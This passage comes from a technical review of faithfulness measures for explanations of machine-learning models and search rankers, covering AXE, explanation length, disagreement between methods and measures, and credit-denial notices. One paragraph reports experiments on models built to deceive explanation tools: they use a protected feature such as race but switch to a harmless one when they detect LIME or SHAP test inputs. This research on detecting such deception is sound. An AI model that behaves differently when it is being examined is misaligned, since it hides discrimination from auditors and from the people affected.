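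Rawal and colleagues avoid altered inputs altogether. Their method, AXE, asks whether the features that an explanation considers important are enough to predict the model's output from real examples:

1. Take the n most important features from the explanation of one input.
2. Find the k other inputs in the dataset that are closest to it on those features, ignoring all the rest.
3. Predict the model's output for the original input from its outputs for these neighbours.
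4. Repeat for every input and report how often the prediction is right.

Their example is a model that outputs 1 whenever feature X₁ is positive and ignores X₂. The data form four clusters, centred on (2, 2), (−2, 2), (−2, −2) and (2, −2). For an input at (2, 2), the model outputs 1 for all the neighbours on X₁, so an explanation that names X₁ predicts the output correctly. It outputs 0 for some neighbours on X₂ and 1 for others, so an explanation that names X₂ does no better than chance.

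PGI also has trouble with this case. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 moves X₁ from 2 to below zero only about three times in 100,000, so PGI is practically zero for both explanations. Noise with a standard deviation of 2 changes the output 16% of the time, and PGI then identifies X₁ correctly, but many of the noisy inputs fall in the empty space between the clusters. Choosing a suitable amount of noise would require knowing where the model's output changes.

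Rawal and colleagues also tested the measures on models designed to deceive. These models make real decisions about credit or crime using only a protected feature, such as sex or race, but switch to a harmless feature when they detect the artificial inputs that LIME or SHAP generates. In ten such settings, the researchers compared explanations naming the protected feature with explanations naming a harmless one. AXE scored the true explanation higher every time, while PGI failed to do so in three settings and PGU in seven. This is strong evidence that tests with artificial inputs can fail in the same way as the methods they evaluate. However, the task suited AXE unusually well. A single feature determined every real decision, so the nearest neighbours on that feature could predict the output almost perfectly.

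AXE has the same weakness as rebuilding a ranking, since it rewards features that predict the output whether or not the model uses them. If the dataset contained a third feature always equal to X₁, an explanation naming the copy would get a perfect score even though the model never uses it. AXE also doesn't take into account the signs of the attributions, so reversing every sign would not change an explanation's score.

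The experiments used only tables of data with two possible outputs, and it is unclear how well the method would work for a ranker that reads text. Few passages in a collection would match the Thai-life passage on "thai", "life" and "fun", and those that did could differ from it in many other ways that affect the score.

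## How does explanation length change the scores?

Explanation length is the number of terms, features, words or sentences that an explanation shows. It affects how much people have to read, and it also raises or lowers many other scores, so a researcher who ignores it can mistake a longer explanation for a more faithful one. For example, a rationale that selects every word of a passage has perfect sufficiency because the ranker receives exactly the text it originally scored, but the user learns nothing from it.

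### Counting terms, sentences and weights

The most direct measure of explanation length is the number of terms on the screen. For an attribution, a researcher can also count the non-zero weights, which may give a much larger number. For example, ridge regression gives a non-zero weight to nearly all of the 31 distinct words in the Thai-life passage, even if the chart shows only five.

Researchers can measure a rationale's length in words or sentences. The four sentences of the Thai-life passage have 8, 7, 18 and 8 words, so one single-sentence rationale can have more than twice as many words as another. Dividing by the length of the text gives a fraction that depends on which text is used. One sentence is 29% of an average MS MARCO passage but less than 2% of an average document. In the experiments by Pandian and colleagues, however, a document's score was the score of its best three-sentence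 chunk, so one sentence could be a third of the text that determined the score.

A simple count also treats large and tiny weights alike. Bhatt and colleagues instead measure complexity by the entropy of the weights, which is low when a few features have most of the weight:

pᵢ = |φᵢ| / Σ |φⱼ|

complexity = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here φᵢ is the weight of feature i, and pᵢ is its share of the total. Complexity is 0 if one feature has all the weight, and ln d if d features share it equally. Raising e to the power of the complexity gives the equivalent number of equally weighted features, which is easier to read. The ten EXS terms for the Thai-life passage have a complexity of 1.97, equivalent to about seven equally weighted terms.

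Two invented sets of weights show how far the counts can disagree:

| Weights | Non-zero weights | Weights above 0.05 | Complexity | Equivalent number of features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.30 | 3 | 3 | 1.09 | 3.0 |
| 0.91 and nine of 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The second explanation has more than three times as many non-zero weights as the first, but only about half the entropy. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) warns that entropy is convenient to compute but may not match how people think of complexity. A user who sees a chart with ten bars has ten to look at, even if nine are tiny, so it makes sense to report both the number of terms shown and the entropy.

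A catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists other options, including the explanation's file size in bytes and the norm. Using file size assumes that simple explanations compress well. The norm measures the overall size of the weights, so it is a poor way to compare EXS with LIRME, whose weights are in different units.

Trying to improve another property of an explanation can make it more complex. In an example from Bhatt and colleagues, two explanations each put all their weight on a different feature. Both have a complexity of 0, but their average has the highest complexity possible for two features.

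Averaging the SHAP explanations of a patient's nearest neighbours, which was meant to make explanations more robust, had a similar effect on hospital data. The average difference between explanations of similar patients fell from 0.47 to 0.31, but complexity rose from 2.33 to 2.61, the equivalent of going from about 10 features to 14. On two smaller datasets, averaging improved robustness and slightly reduced complexity.

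### Longer explanations preserve more of the output

Suppose a ranker starts every passage at a score of 0.10. For the Thai-life passage, it adds 0.20 for "thai", 0.15 for "life", 0.10 for "fun" and 0.05 for each of seven other words, for a total of 0.90. The passage's remaining 21 distinct words have no effect.

Longer explanations can get better sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores even with words picked at random and no knowledge of how the ranker works. Keeping ten distinct words at random preserves an average score of 0.36, so the average sufficiency is 0.54. Sufficiency improves to 0.28 with 20 random words and to a perfect 0 with all 31. Comprehensiveness improves too, because deleting more words removes more of the score.

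Longer explanations of whole rankings also score higher. Singh and colleagues note that the full set of features trivially has the highest possible validity because it reproduces the original order exactly, so they limited explanations to a fixed number of features. The validity of their greedy explanations rose when they raised this limit from 3 to 5, 7 and 10.

Pandian and colleagues varied the length of text rationales and measured the effect on Mean Rank Correlation (MRC), the agreement between the original ranking and one based on the rationales alone. MRC rose when they selected more word windows from each passage. They expected this because the selected text gets closer to the whole passage.

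Wider windows also raised MRC for most of the neural rankers, but it usually fell when the width increased from 9 words to 11. Pandian and colleagues suggest that very wide windows include text unrelated to the query. The fall can't continue indefinitely, because a window as wide as the passage would reproduce the original ranking. With only 54 queries, a small fall could also be due to chance.

Length can't explain why sentences had a higher MRC than word windows, because the sentence rationales were usually shorter. For example, a one-sentence rationale for the Thai-life passage has at most 18 words, whereas six windows of five words cover up to 30 of the passage's 41 words. At equal length, the gap in MRC would probably have been wider.

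### Some scores fall as explanations get longer

Pandian and colleagues also measured how well rationales overlap with passages that assessors judged relevant. Their Mean Explanation Relevance is the average similarity between each selected sentence and the relevant passage closest to it. When they selected more sentences from each document, MRC mostly rose but Mean Explanation Relevance fell.

Mean Explanation Relevance is an average, so it can fall even when a longer rationale contains more relevant text. If the first sentence has a similarity of 0.6 and the second has 0.3, adding the second lowers the average to 0.45. Later sentences are likely to be less relevant because the method first selects those with the largest effect on the ranker. A researcher would favour short rationales if they looked only at Mean Explanation Relevance, but long ones if they looked only at MRC.

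Agreement with a decision tree's own tests can also fall for reasons unrelated to the explanation method. Rahnama and Bütepage used AUC to measure how well LIRME and EXS identify the K most important features in their tree references. As K grew, the average AUC fell steadily for the decision tree and less clearly for LambdaMART. Both methods could score highly at finding the single most important feature in the impurity-based reference. The lower scores at larger K do not necessarily mean that the methods get the remaining features wrong.

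Each path through the decision tree tests at most four features, so with K = 10, at least six of the reference's "top ten" are untested features, all tied at zero. Suppose a path tests four features, an explanation ranks those four first, and the software breaks ties at random. The four tested features always rank above those outside the top ten, but the six untested ones do so only half the time. The explanation makes no mistakes, yet its expected AUC is (4 × 1 + 6 × 0.5)/10, or 0.70.

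The same calculation gives 0.90 for K = 5, Rahnama and Bütepage's default, and 0.60 for K = 20, so part of the fall in AUC comes from the reference. LambdaMART's deeper trees can test more features and so leave fewer ties, which may be why its scores fell less clearly. The path tested four features for the document on which LIRME and EXS both scored 0.6 with K = 10, so their score was not far below the expected limit of 0.7.

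In Verma and Ganguly's experiments, longer explanations did not raise LIRME's correctness above 30%, probably because cosine similarity depends mostly on the largest weights.

For example, the first EXS term for the Thai-life passage, "life", scores 0 against the ten terms that Agarwal derived from relevant passages, because it is not among them. Adding "thai" raises the score to 0.51, and adding "fun" lowers it to 0.44. The next seven terms lower it only to 0.40.

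### Comparing explanations of equal length

The simplest remedy is to compare methods at the same length, but the result can depend on which length the researcher chooses. Suppose two methods explain the invented ranker's score of 0.90. Method A finds the three strongest words first, but only two of its next seven words have any effect. Method B finds all ten words that matter but puts them in a poor order, with "thai" first, "life" fifth and "fun" eighth. The table shows the sufficiency of each method's list, where lower is better:

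| Terms shown | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| Average over lengths 1 to 5 | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Average over lengths 1 to 10 | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Method A has better sufficiency at three terms, and method B has better sufficiency at ten. Under the definition Shanklin and colleagues use, two measures are non-equivalent if they rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. Sufficiency at three terms and sufficiency at ten are therefore effectively different measures. If a search interface shows three terms, the result at three matters to its users.

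Random explanations also need to be the same length as the explanations they are compared with. In this example, 20 random words have an average sufficiency of 0.28, which is better than either method's first five terms. Five random words average 0.67, which is worse than either method's first five terms.

Such reversals also happen with real data. Bhatt and colleagues calculated faithfulness correlation on hospital data by replacing sets of 10 or 20 features with zeros. Set size is different from explanation length, but the researcher also has to choose it. They compared six methods, including DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, which both use a neural network's internals to calculate importance. With sets of 10, DeepLIFT scored highest, at 0.84, compared with 0.66 for integrated gradients. With sets of 20, DeepLIFT fell to 0.43 and integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.68.

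Bhatt and colleagues write that faithfulness increases with set size until the sets contain all the informative features. Their hospital results only partly fit this, since scores rose for three methods and fell for the other three when set size increased from 10 to 20.

Setting a common limit doesn't guarantee equal lengths either. Singh and colleagues' greedy algorithms may stop before reaching it. For one query from Web10K, their basic version selected five features, and a version designed to avoid redundancy selected three. The basic version had much better completeness (−0.1 against −0.6), meaning that the ranker was less able to reproduce its order without that version's features.

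Singh and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy, because the basic version selected two closely related scores for the page's body text. But the basic version also removed two more features from the ranker's input. They could have separated the two causes by comparing the shorter explanation with the first three features of the longer one.

Averaging over several lengths avoids relying on a single cut-off, but the result still depends on the range chosen. In the table above, method A has the better average over lengths 1 to 5, but method B does over lengths 1 to 10. Akhavan Rahnama and colleagues averaged this way when they tested explanations of LambdaMART. They replaced between 10% and 50% of the features with their average values, recorded how much the ranker's output changed, and summarised the results by the area under the curve.

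On Web10K, which has 136 features, these cut-offs correspond to about 14 to 68 features. Few users would read a list that long, and the score doesn't separately measure how well a method finds the top three features. Plotting the score against length avoids this problem because readers can look up the length they intend to use. The plot also shows where one method overtakes the other.

### Searching for the smallest sufficient set

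A researcher can also fix the score and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, instead of fixing the length and measuring the score. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* describes one such measure, effective complexity, which Nguyen and Martínez proposed in 2020. It is the smallest number of important features a researcher must keep to hold the expected loss in the model's performance within a chosen tolerance. Unlike entropy, it depends on the model's behaviour as well as on the weights.

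For the two methods in the table, a tolerance of 0.35 gives an effective length of three terms for method A and five for method B. With a tolerance of 0.10, method B needs eight terms, and method A doesn't meet it with ten or fewer. The researcher still has to justify the tolerance, but that may be easier than justifying a length. For example, the tolerance could be the largest drop in score that would keep the passage in first place.

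Effective complexity takes the order of importance from an existing explanation. In 2019, Brandon Carter and colleagues proposed searching for a small sufficient set directly, using only the model's outputs. Their procedure removes features one at a time, each time choosing the one whose removal leaves the model's score highest. It then starts from an empty input and adds features back in reverse order of removal until the score reaches a threshold.

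For example, the three-word ranker from earlier scored 0.90 with "thai", "life" and "fun" all present. Removing "fun" lowers the score least, to 0.85, so the procedure removes it first. It removes "life" next, because "thai" alone scores 0.50 and "life" alone scores only 0.30. With a threshold of 0.80, the procedure puts back "thai" and then "life", and stops at 0.85. A threshold of 0.50 would give "thai" alone, and a threshold of 0.88 would require all three words.

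For the 31 distinct words of the Thai-life passage, the removal stage takes about 500 runs of the ranker, whereas testing every possible set would take about 2 billion. However, the faster procedure may miss the smallest set. Suppose a ranker gives a high score to any passage that contains either "fun" or both "thai" and "life". If the search removes "fun" first, it ends with "thai" and "life", although "fun" alone would have been enough.

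Carter and colleagues also repeat the search on the features that remain, to find other sets that are sufficient on their own. If either "everyday" or "life" is enough, the first search finds one and the second finds the other. But all these searches run the model on fragments of text, so they have the same weakness as deletion tests.

### Is a shorter explanation better?

DFKI's catalogue describes compact explanations as generally easier to understand. In 2019, Isaac Lage and colleagues tested how the length and complexity of if-then rule sets affected people's performance, and found that some kinds of complexity affected it more than others. Singh and colleagues cite this work as evidence that longer explanations harm human decisions. The study supports a preference for brevity, but people read a set of rules differently from a list of words, so it doesn't show how many terms an explanation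 of a search result should contain.

Brevity also has no direct connection to faithfulness. Bhatt and colleagues acknowledge that an explanation using every feature may be faithful but too hard to understand. They developed ways to combine several explanations into a simpler one. For one image of a handwritten digit, they reduced complexity from 3.69 to 3.21, equivalent to going from about 40 pixels to 25. The search for a simpler combination uses only the entropy of the weights and never runs the model, so lower complexity is not evidence that the result describes the model equally well.

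Some models have no short faithful explanation. The invented ranker that uses ten words is a mild example. Its three strongest words preserve a score of only 0.55 out of 0.90, and no other three words preserve more. Preserving 0.80 takes at least eight words. If a ranker instead added 0.03 for each of 30 words, any three words would account for a tenth of the score, so there would be no reason to choose one set of three over another.

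Singh and colleagues' exhaustive searches suggest that real rankers differ in how well three features can reproduce their order. On MQ2008, the best sets of three came fairly close. On Web10K, they reached a validity of only about 0.3 for all three rankers, meaning they put about 65% of document pairs in the same order as the ranker. The search covered all 410,040 ways to choose three of Web10K's 136 features, so a poor search method doesn't explain the low score.

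The rankers may combine many weak signals on Web10K, or they may respond badly when most of their features are missing. Web10K's rankings are also longer, so a set of features is less likely to reproduce the order by chance. Five features might reproduce the order much better than three, but there are about 360 million sets of five, too many to test in practice.

A designer who has room for only three terms can still show how much the list leaves out. For the invented ranker, the designer could list "thai", "life" and "fun" and note that they contribute 0.45 of the 0.80 points from the passage's words. Users would then know that nearly half of the explanation is missing.

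## Do the measures agree with one another?

Explanation methods often give different answers about the same output, as EXS and LIRME did about "sanuk", so an engineer who doubts one explanation may not resolve that doubt by getting a second from another method. Scoring both and keeping the better one may not resolve it either, because the measures can rank explanations in different orders.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

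Some researchers have treated agreement between methods as a sign of quality. In 2019, Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace argued against using attention weights as explanations, partly because the weights correlated weakly with other methods' rankings of words. In *Order in the Court*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2021) checked whether established methods agree with one another. They applied LIME, integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and two approximations of SHAP to 500 texts from each of five datasets. The classifiers were a BiLSTM, an older kind of network that reads text in both directions, and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT.

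The average Kendall's tau between methods was 0.27. It was 0.43 for the BiLSTM but only 0.11 for DistilBERT. A tau of 0.11 means that two methods put about 55% of word pairs in the same order. On film-review sentences, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT had a tau of 0.87 for the BiLSTM and 0.05 for DistilBERT.

Tau may exaggerate the disagreement, because it counts the order of filler words whose importance is close to zero. *Easy to Decide, Hard to Agree* (2023) argues that rank correlation is a poor measure of agreement and recommends Pearson's correlation, which uses the weights. But tau was much higher for the BiLSTM on the same texts, so the choice of measure probably doesn't fully explain the disagreement.

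Neely and colleagues don't take low agreement to mean that at most one of these methods is close to a correct explanation of DistilBERT, because that would assume there is only one correct ranking of the words. A ranking captures only a small part of a model's behaviour, so several different rankings may be equally faithful. High agreement is also weak evidence of quality. One of the SHAP approximations builds on integrated gradients, and the two had a tau of 0.97 on the film reviews with the BiLSTM, but they would probably share any errors too. Low agreement does show that an engineer can't swap one method for another and expect the same answer.

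Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. All but one said that the importance values from different methods are not directly comparable. They looked instead at which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each one raised or lowered the output.

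Krishna and colleagues built measures of agreement from these answers. The strictest is the share of the top k features with the same position and sign in both explanations. For a classifier of news topics, with k = 11, most pairs of methods scored below 0.1, or about one feature in eleven. Sampling noise is unlikely to be the cause of these low scores, because the researchers had increased the sample sizes until the explanations stopped changing much.

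They also showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which one they would rely on. About a third of the participants' reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned how well the explanation matched intuition. Choosing by intuition favours plausible explanations, whether or not they are faithful. Fourteen participants had encountered such conflicts at work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the conflict, and two suggested measuring fidelity (faithfulness). The paper's headline figure, that 86% lacked a principled approach, is based on these 14 people.

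*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them. This may be useful for a new model, but an engineer can't use it to determine which explanation of an existing model is right.

Neely and colleagues recommend testing explanations directly. They point to *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), which scores several properties separately. One test masks from 0 to 100% of the words in order of importance and records how the classifier's performance falls. Another measures how well the explanation predicts the classifier's confidence. These tests at least compare the explanation with the model, but they may not all favour the same explanation.

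### A conflict between two exact scores

Suppose that three words, A, B and C, affect a ranker's score for a passage:

| Words present | Score |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 |
| A alone | 0.50 |
| B alone | 0.20 |
| B and C (A deleted) | 0.80 |
| A and C (B deleted) | 0.55 |

One rationale selects A and another selects B. Keeping only A loses 0.40 of the score and keeping only B loses 0.70, so A is better on sufficiency. Deleting A loses 0.10 and deleting B loses 0.35, so B is better on comprehensiveness.

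This could happen if A is "thai", B is "customs" and C is "thailand". "Thai" has a larger effect than "customs" on its own, but removing it matters less because "thailand" conveys nearly the same thing, while no other word can replace "customs". Averaging the two measures would narrowly favour A, because A leads by 0.30 on sufficiency and B leads by 0.25 on comprehensiveness. But the average would hide the useful finding that the two words matter in different ways.

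Shanklin and colleagues prove that, for the same output, a different attribution can score best on each of three measures: infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their invented model has four features, and adding a feature never lowers its score. The full input scores 20, and deleting feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. An attribution with exactly these values has zero infidelity when the test deletes one feature at a time. But deleting features 3 and 4 together lowers the score by 19, so an attribution that ranks those two highest scores best on comprehensiveness. A third attribution, which ranks features 2 and 3 highest, scores best on sufficiency.

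### Disagreement in experiments

Invented examples show that conflicts are possible, but not how often they occur. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) looked for conflicts in explanations of an image classifier, using 10,000 small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset, four attribution methods, and an edge detector that ignores the classifier. One test replaced up to 100 of the 1,024 pixels, starting with those the explanation ranked most important. If the explanation is good, the classifier's score should fall quickly. Another test started with the least important pixels, so the score should fall slowly.

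The two tests produced nearly opposite rankings. SHAP and gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, did best when the most important pixels were removed first. When the least important were removed first, gradient × input came last and the edge detector was in the top two.

The reversal occurs partly because the classifier's score had little room to rise on many images. SHAP and gradient × input give negative importance to pixels that count against the predicted class, and the second test replaces those pixels first. Replacing them should raise the score, but the classifier was already more than 99% confident on 59% of the images. On the 1,600 images where its confidence was 80% or lower, both methods did better than random deletion.

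Tomsett and colleagues also used a measure that replaces one pixel at a time and correlates the change in score with the pixel's importance. Across images, this measure's correlation with the most-important-first test ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for gradient-based sensitivity analysis. High scores are good on one of the two deletion tests and low scores are good on the other. The two tests had a correlation of 0.77 for SHAP, so if the correlation uses the raw scores, SHAP tended to do badly on one test on images where it did well on the other.

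Even a single measure ranked the methods differently from image to image. Tomsett and colleagues calculated Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 if the ranking is the same for every image and 0 if it is random. No measure exceeded 0.48, and values below 0.65 are usually considered unreliable. However, alpha counts any change in ranking between images as disagreement. SHAP may describe the classifier better on a photograph of a frog than on one of a ship, in which case a reliable measure would also change its ranking. The researchers stress that their results concern one model and show only that such measures can be unreliable.

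*The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* (Barr, Fatsi and colleagues, 2023) found that measures also disagree about explanations of classifiers for tabular data. The disagreement extends to explanations that language models write in sentences. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026), two faithfulness measures gave opposite results for an average of 48% of the explanations for one set of questions.

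In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) applied five measures to explanations of three kinds of model on 32 datasets. They compared LIME, SHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average. The table shows four of the measures for models of middling accuracy, on inputs that all the models classified correctly.

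| Measure | LIME | SHAP | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness estimate (high is good) | 0.196 | 0.450 | 0.905 |
| Selectivity (low is good) | 0.495 | 0.500 | 0.488 |
| Average sensitivity (low is good) | 0.170 | 1.110 | 0.134 |
| Maximum sensitivity (low is good) | 0.375 | 1.765 | 0.837 |

The faithfulness estimate correlates each feature's importance with the change in output when the test alters that feature. Selectivity replaces features in order of importance and records how much of the output remains. Both are meant to measure faithfulness, but feature ablation leads by a wide margin on the faithfulness estimate and only barely on selectivity. The likely reason, according to Pereira and colleagues, is that feature ablation and the faithfulness estimate alter the input in much the same way.

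The two measures also rank LIME and SHAP differently. Pereira and colleagues divided the models into ten bands by accuracy. On correctly classified inputs, SHAP has the better average faithfulness estimate in all ten bands, while LIME has the better average selectivity in eight, usually by less than 0.02. LIME and SHAP used only 200 altered copies per explanation, and the datasets averaged 93 features, so sampling noise may have affected both methods.

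The two sensitivity measures test robustness. Feature ablation is slightly more robust than LIME on average, but its worst cases are worse. An auditor who cares about rare failures would therefore choose LIME, while one who cares about typical behaviour might choose feature ablation.

*Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI* (2024) reports a similar advantage on images. Occlusion, which hides patches of an image, ranks high on a measure that also alters whole regions and lower on measures that alter pixels in finer steps. A researcher who used only measures that resemble occlusion would conclude that occlusion was the best method.

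One study reports better agreement. Barile, d'Amato and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study of the Consistency between Protocols for Evaluating Explanations*, worked with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "Paris, capital of, France". Models predict missing links, and an explanation is a path of one or two known facts that connects the same two things. The researchers compared three ways of evaluating such explanations:

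- Retraining removes the facts in the explanations, trains the model again and measures how much worse its predictions become.
- Recall is the share of predictions for which the method finds any explanation.
- Support counts similar facts in the graph that have a similar explanation.

Researchers tested three versions of an explanation method, each measuring similarity differently, on three models and two graphs. Over all 18 combinations, the retraining scores correlated with recall and support at 0.49 to 0.65, and they concluded that the evaluations are consistent overall.

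This conclusion is too generous, because the correlations mix differences between explanation methods with differences between models and graphs. For the model TransE alone, the correlation between retraining and support was about −0.95. The six results behind it form two clusters, one for each graph, so the figure mostly compares the graphs. A researcher usually wants to know which explanation method is best for a given model and graph. The published scores give these winners, using the fall in mean reciprocal rank (how high the model places the right answer) for retraining:

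| Model and graph | Best on retraining | Best on recall | Best on support |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransE, DB100K | Euclidean | semantic | semantic |
| ConvE, DB100K | cosine | semantic | cosine |
| ComplEx, DB100K | Euclidean | cosine | cosine |
| TransE, YAGO4-20 | semantic | semantic | cosine |
| ConvE, YAGO4-20 | semantic | semantic | semantic |
| ComplEx, YAGO4-20 | semantic | semantic | cosine |

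The same version scores best on both retraining and support in two cases out of six, which is what random choices would give on average. Retraining and recall agree in three cases. Many of the differences between versions are tiny, so some of these results may be due to noise.

### Three choices behind each measure

Shanklin and colleagues describe measures of faithfulness in a common form so that researchers can see exactly where two of them differ. They call this form a faithfulness functional:

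faithfulness of e = 𝒜 over ω of ℓ(ω)

Here e is the explanation, and ω is a comparison between the original input and an altered one. The assessment ℓ turns the model's scores for the two inputs into a number or pair of numbers measuring how well the model's response fits the explanation. The aggregation 𝒜 combines the assessments into one score, usually by averaging them.

Several conditions keep these parts separate. The procedure may not use further model outputs to select the comparisons, and the assessment may use only the model's scores for the two inputs. The explanation must affect either the comparisons or the assessment. The rewritten measure must also rank every pair of explanations exactly as the original does.

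Shanklin and colleagues rewrite eight measures this way and sort them into three families. The table uses minus signs where needed so that higher values are better for every measure.

| Family | Measure | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correspondence | Infidelity | random changes to the input | −(error in the predicted drop)² | average |
| Correspondence | Faithfulness correlation | random sets of features replaced | drop in score, paired with summed attributions | correlation |
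| Dependence | Comprehensiveness | rationale deleted | drop in score | single value |
| Dependence | AOPC | top features replaced step by step | drop in score | average |
| Dependence | PGI | noise added to top features | size of the change | average |
| Retained support | Sufficiency | only the rationale kept | −(drop in score) | single value |
| Retained support | Insertion | top features restored step by step | score | average |
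| Retained support | PGU | noise added to the other features | −(size of the change) | average |

Tomsett and colleagues scored their deletion tests with AOPC, the area over the perturbation curve. An insertion test starts from a blurred image and restores the most important pixels first.

The table shows that comprehensiveness and AOPC assess the change in the same way, so if they disagree, the cause must be a difference in which features are removed or what replaces them. PGI differs from both because it doesn't depend on the direction of the change. If adding noise to a feature raises a passage's score, an explanation that names the feature gets a better PGI. But if deleting the words a rationale selects raises the passage's score, the rationale gets a worse comprehensiveness result.

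The functional does not cover every test. ROAR changes the model as well as the input, so it needs a more general form.

### Competing concepts, open details or noisy measurements

Shanklin and colleagues favour the view that measures disagree because researchers share one concept of faithfulness that leaves details open. On this view, an explanation is faithful if its claims about the model are true, but each measure tests a different claim, and the intended use of the explanation should determine which one to test. Measures could also disagree because researchers have competing concepts of faithfulness, or because they are noisy estimates of a single quantity.

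In the three-word example, the sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores conflict because the two measures test different claims. The scores are exact, so noise isn't the cause and rerunning the ranker wouldn't resolve the conflict. Checking which measure is better would therefore be pointless.

However, some of the experimental disagreement looks like measurement error. When Tomsett and colleagues replaced pixels with random colours instead of the dataset's average colour, the order of some methods changed. Most people who ask why a classifier recognised a frog have no reason to prefer either replacement. Shanklin and colleagues accept that the choice of replacement value may sometimes be a matter of measurement.

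*A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (2024) tested measures on explanations known to be perfectly faithful. Faithfulness correlation averaged 0.79 and the faithfulness estimate 0.78, but region perturbation indicated very low fidelity. The altered images were unnatural, which may have lowered the scores through measurement error. The measures may also have tested a different definition of importance from the one under which the explanations were perfect.

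*A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) proposes choosing measures by how often they correctly identify the more faithful of two explanations. This is sensible, but someone must first decide which explanation is more faithful. In the three-word example, that depends on whether the rationale is meant to show that a word is enough to produce the ranker's output or that it is necessary for that output.

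The case against competing concepts is weaker. Shanklin and colleagues point out that all eight measures judge explanations by the model's scores for different inputs. But the functional covers only measures that do this, so the shared standard partly results from how they selected the measures. They limit their conclusion to measures of this kind and accept that the three accounts can overlap.

The eight measures cannot distinguish the two decision trees that test "thai" and "life" in opposite orders. The trees give every passage the same score, so any explanation gets the same result for both trees on every measure, even though their path-based references differ. An engineer who says that a faithful explanation must describe the model's internal steps has a different concept of faithfulness from a user who cares only about the model's outputs. More detail about the comparisons would not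 settle their disagreement.

### Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues test their view on the notices that give American applicants the principal reasons for a credit denial. Official guidance requires these reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. Congress wanted the notices to discourage discrimination and help applicants understand where they fell short.

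In 2022, Vijayan Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference profile that the lender would approve. Their method uses Shapley values to divide the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares.

Shanklin and colleagues show that this procedure is equivalent to choosing the notice that scores highest on a variant of faithfulness correlation. Each comparison replaces some of the applicant's factors with those of the reference profile. The measure then correlates the drop in score with the fraction of the notice's factors that were replaced. The procedure therefore depends on the choice of reference profile and the treatment of interacting factors, and both need justification.

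The purpose of the notice largely determines the first choice. The notice is meant to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving the loan, so the reference should be someone who only just qualifies, like the applicants near the pass mark in the official guidance. The procedure allows such a reference, but Nair and colleagues illustrate it with a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile on every factor.

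Attribution is harder when factors interact. In Shanklin and colleagues' example, a short credit history and high utilization (using much of the available credit) together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Delinquency, meaning missed payments, adds 3, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the joint effect into 2 and 2, so a notice with two reasons lists delinquency and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the utilization would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either factor in the notice. If the utilization figure were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

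Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would put credit history and utilization first. But this has its own flaw, which appears when the applicant corrects both factors in the notice:

| Factors in the notice | Total Shapley share | Drop from the better single correction | Drop from correcting both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delinquency and inquiries | 5.5 | 3 | 5.5 |
| Credit history and utilization | 4 | 4 | 4 |
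| Utilization and delinquency | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Correcting both credit history and utilization removes the same 4 points as correcting just one of them. The notice that helps most when the applicant corrects both factors it names is the one listing utilization and delinquency, a pair that neither ranking selects. That notice also helps an applicant whose utilization figure is wrong, but it is a poor one for an applicant whose credit history is wrong.

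Correcting one factor at a time fails completely in another of Shanklin and colleagues' cases, where a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. Correcting only one leaves the penalty in place, so ranking factors by single corrections would give both an importance of zero, although together they account for the whole penalty.

Shanklin and colleagues therefore do not settle how to treat interactions. Their case supports the view that knowing how an explanation will be used can narrow the choice of measure, but a notice has several uses, and different reasons can suit different uses. A general comparison of explanation methods has no particular use in mind, so the choice is even less constrained. A researcher can then report measures from different families and say which claim each one tests.

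Choosing a measure to suit the intended use also creates an opportunity for abuse. A lender that chose its measure after seeing the possible notices could pick one that made a convenient notice look faithful. Shanklin and colleagues recommend reporting the comparisons, the assessment and the aggregation, and the reasons for them, so that others can challenge the choice. An auditor could go further and require the lender to commit to all three before it generates any notices.

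## Can an unfaithful explanation still score well?

A tool that never runs the ranker can still get a perfect score for its explanations. Three invented tools show how:

- The fixed-list tool returns "best, free, information" for every passage.
- The relevance tool returns the typical words of documents that assessors judged relevant to the query, with the weights that LIRME's reference gives them.
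- The whole-passage tool returns every word of the passage and treats them all as equally important.

The table shows their scores on the Thai-life passage. Correctness is the cosine similarity with the ten reference terms that Agarwal calculated. Sufficiency uses the invented ranker that scores the passage at 0.90, of which "thai" contributes 0.20.

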